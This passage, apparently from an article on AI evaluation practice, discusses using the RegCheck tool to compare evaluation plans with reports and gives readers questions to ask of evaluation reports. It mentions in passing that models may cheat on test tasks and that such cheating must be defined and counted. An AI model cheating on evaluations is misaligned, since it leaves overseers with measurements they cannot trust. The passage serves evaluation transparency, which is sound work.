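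RegCheck has ready-made lists of points to check for psychology, medicine, economics and animal research. An AI evaluator would have to write its own list, with points such as the token limit, the definition of cheating and the rule for restarting runs. Because their plans are often secret, evaluators would probably want to run the tool on their own computers, which is possible. They should also avoid using a developer's model to check a report about that developer.

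The tool can find only what is in the documents. If staff restarted 20 runs and mentioned it nowhere, the plan and the report would appear to match, and someone would have to check the run logs to find the restarts. Cummins and colleagues suggest that the same approach could compare a written description of an analysis with the code that carries it out. That might have caught the unwanted penalty that METR corrected in March 2026, which was in the code but not in the intended method.

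### Questions for a reader

Most readers will never run such a comparison, but they can check whether an evaluation report answers a few questions. A missing answer is a reason to put less weight on the exact number, but it isn't evidence of misconduct.

- Is the evaluator measuring the best a model can do, comparing it with other models, or testing its safeguards?
- Which rules did the evaluator fix before seeing results, and can anyone else confirm the date?
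- What would the headline number be if cheating, refusals or broken tasks counted differently?
- How many test setups did staff try, and did they report them all?
- What did staff change after seeing results, who decided, and did they apply the change to every model?
- How did they look for cheating and faulty tasks, and how many cases did they find?
- Could the developer approve, edit or cut the report, and how much of the evidence did it supply?
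- Has anyone outside the evaluator and the developer seen the data, the transcripts or the full list of changes?
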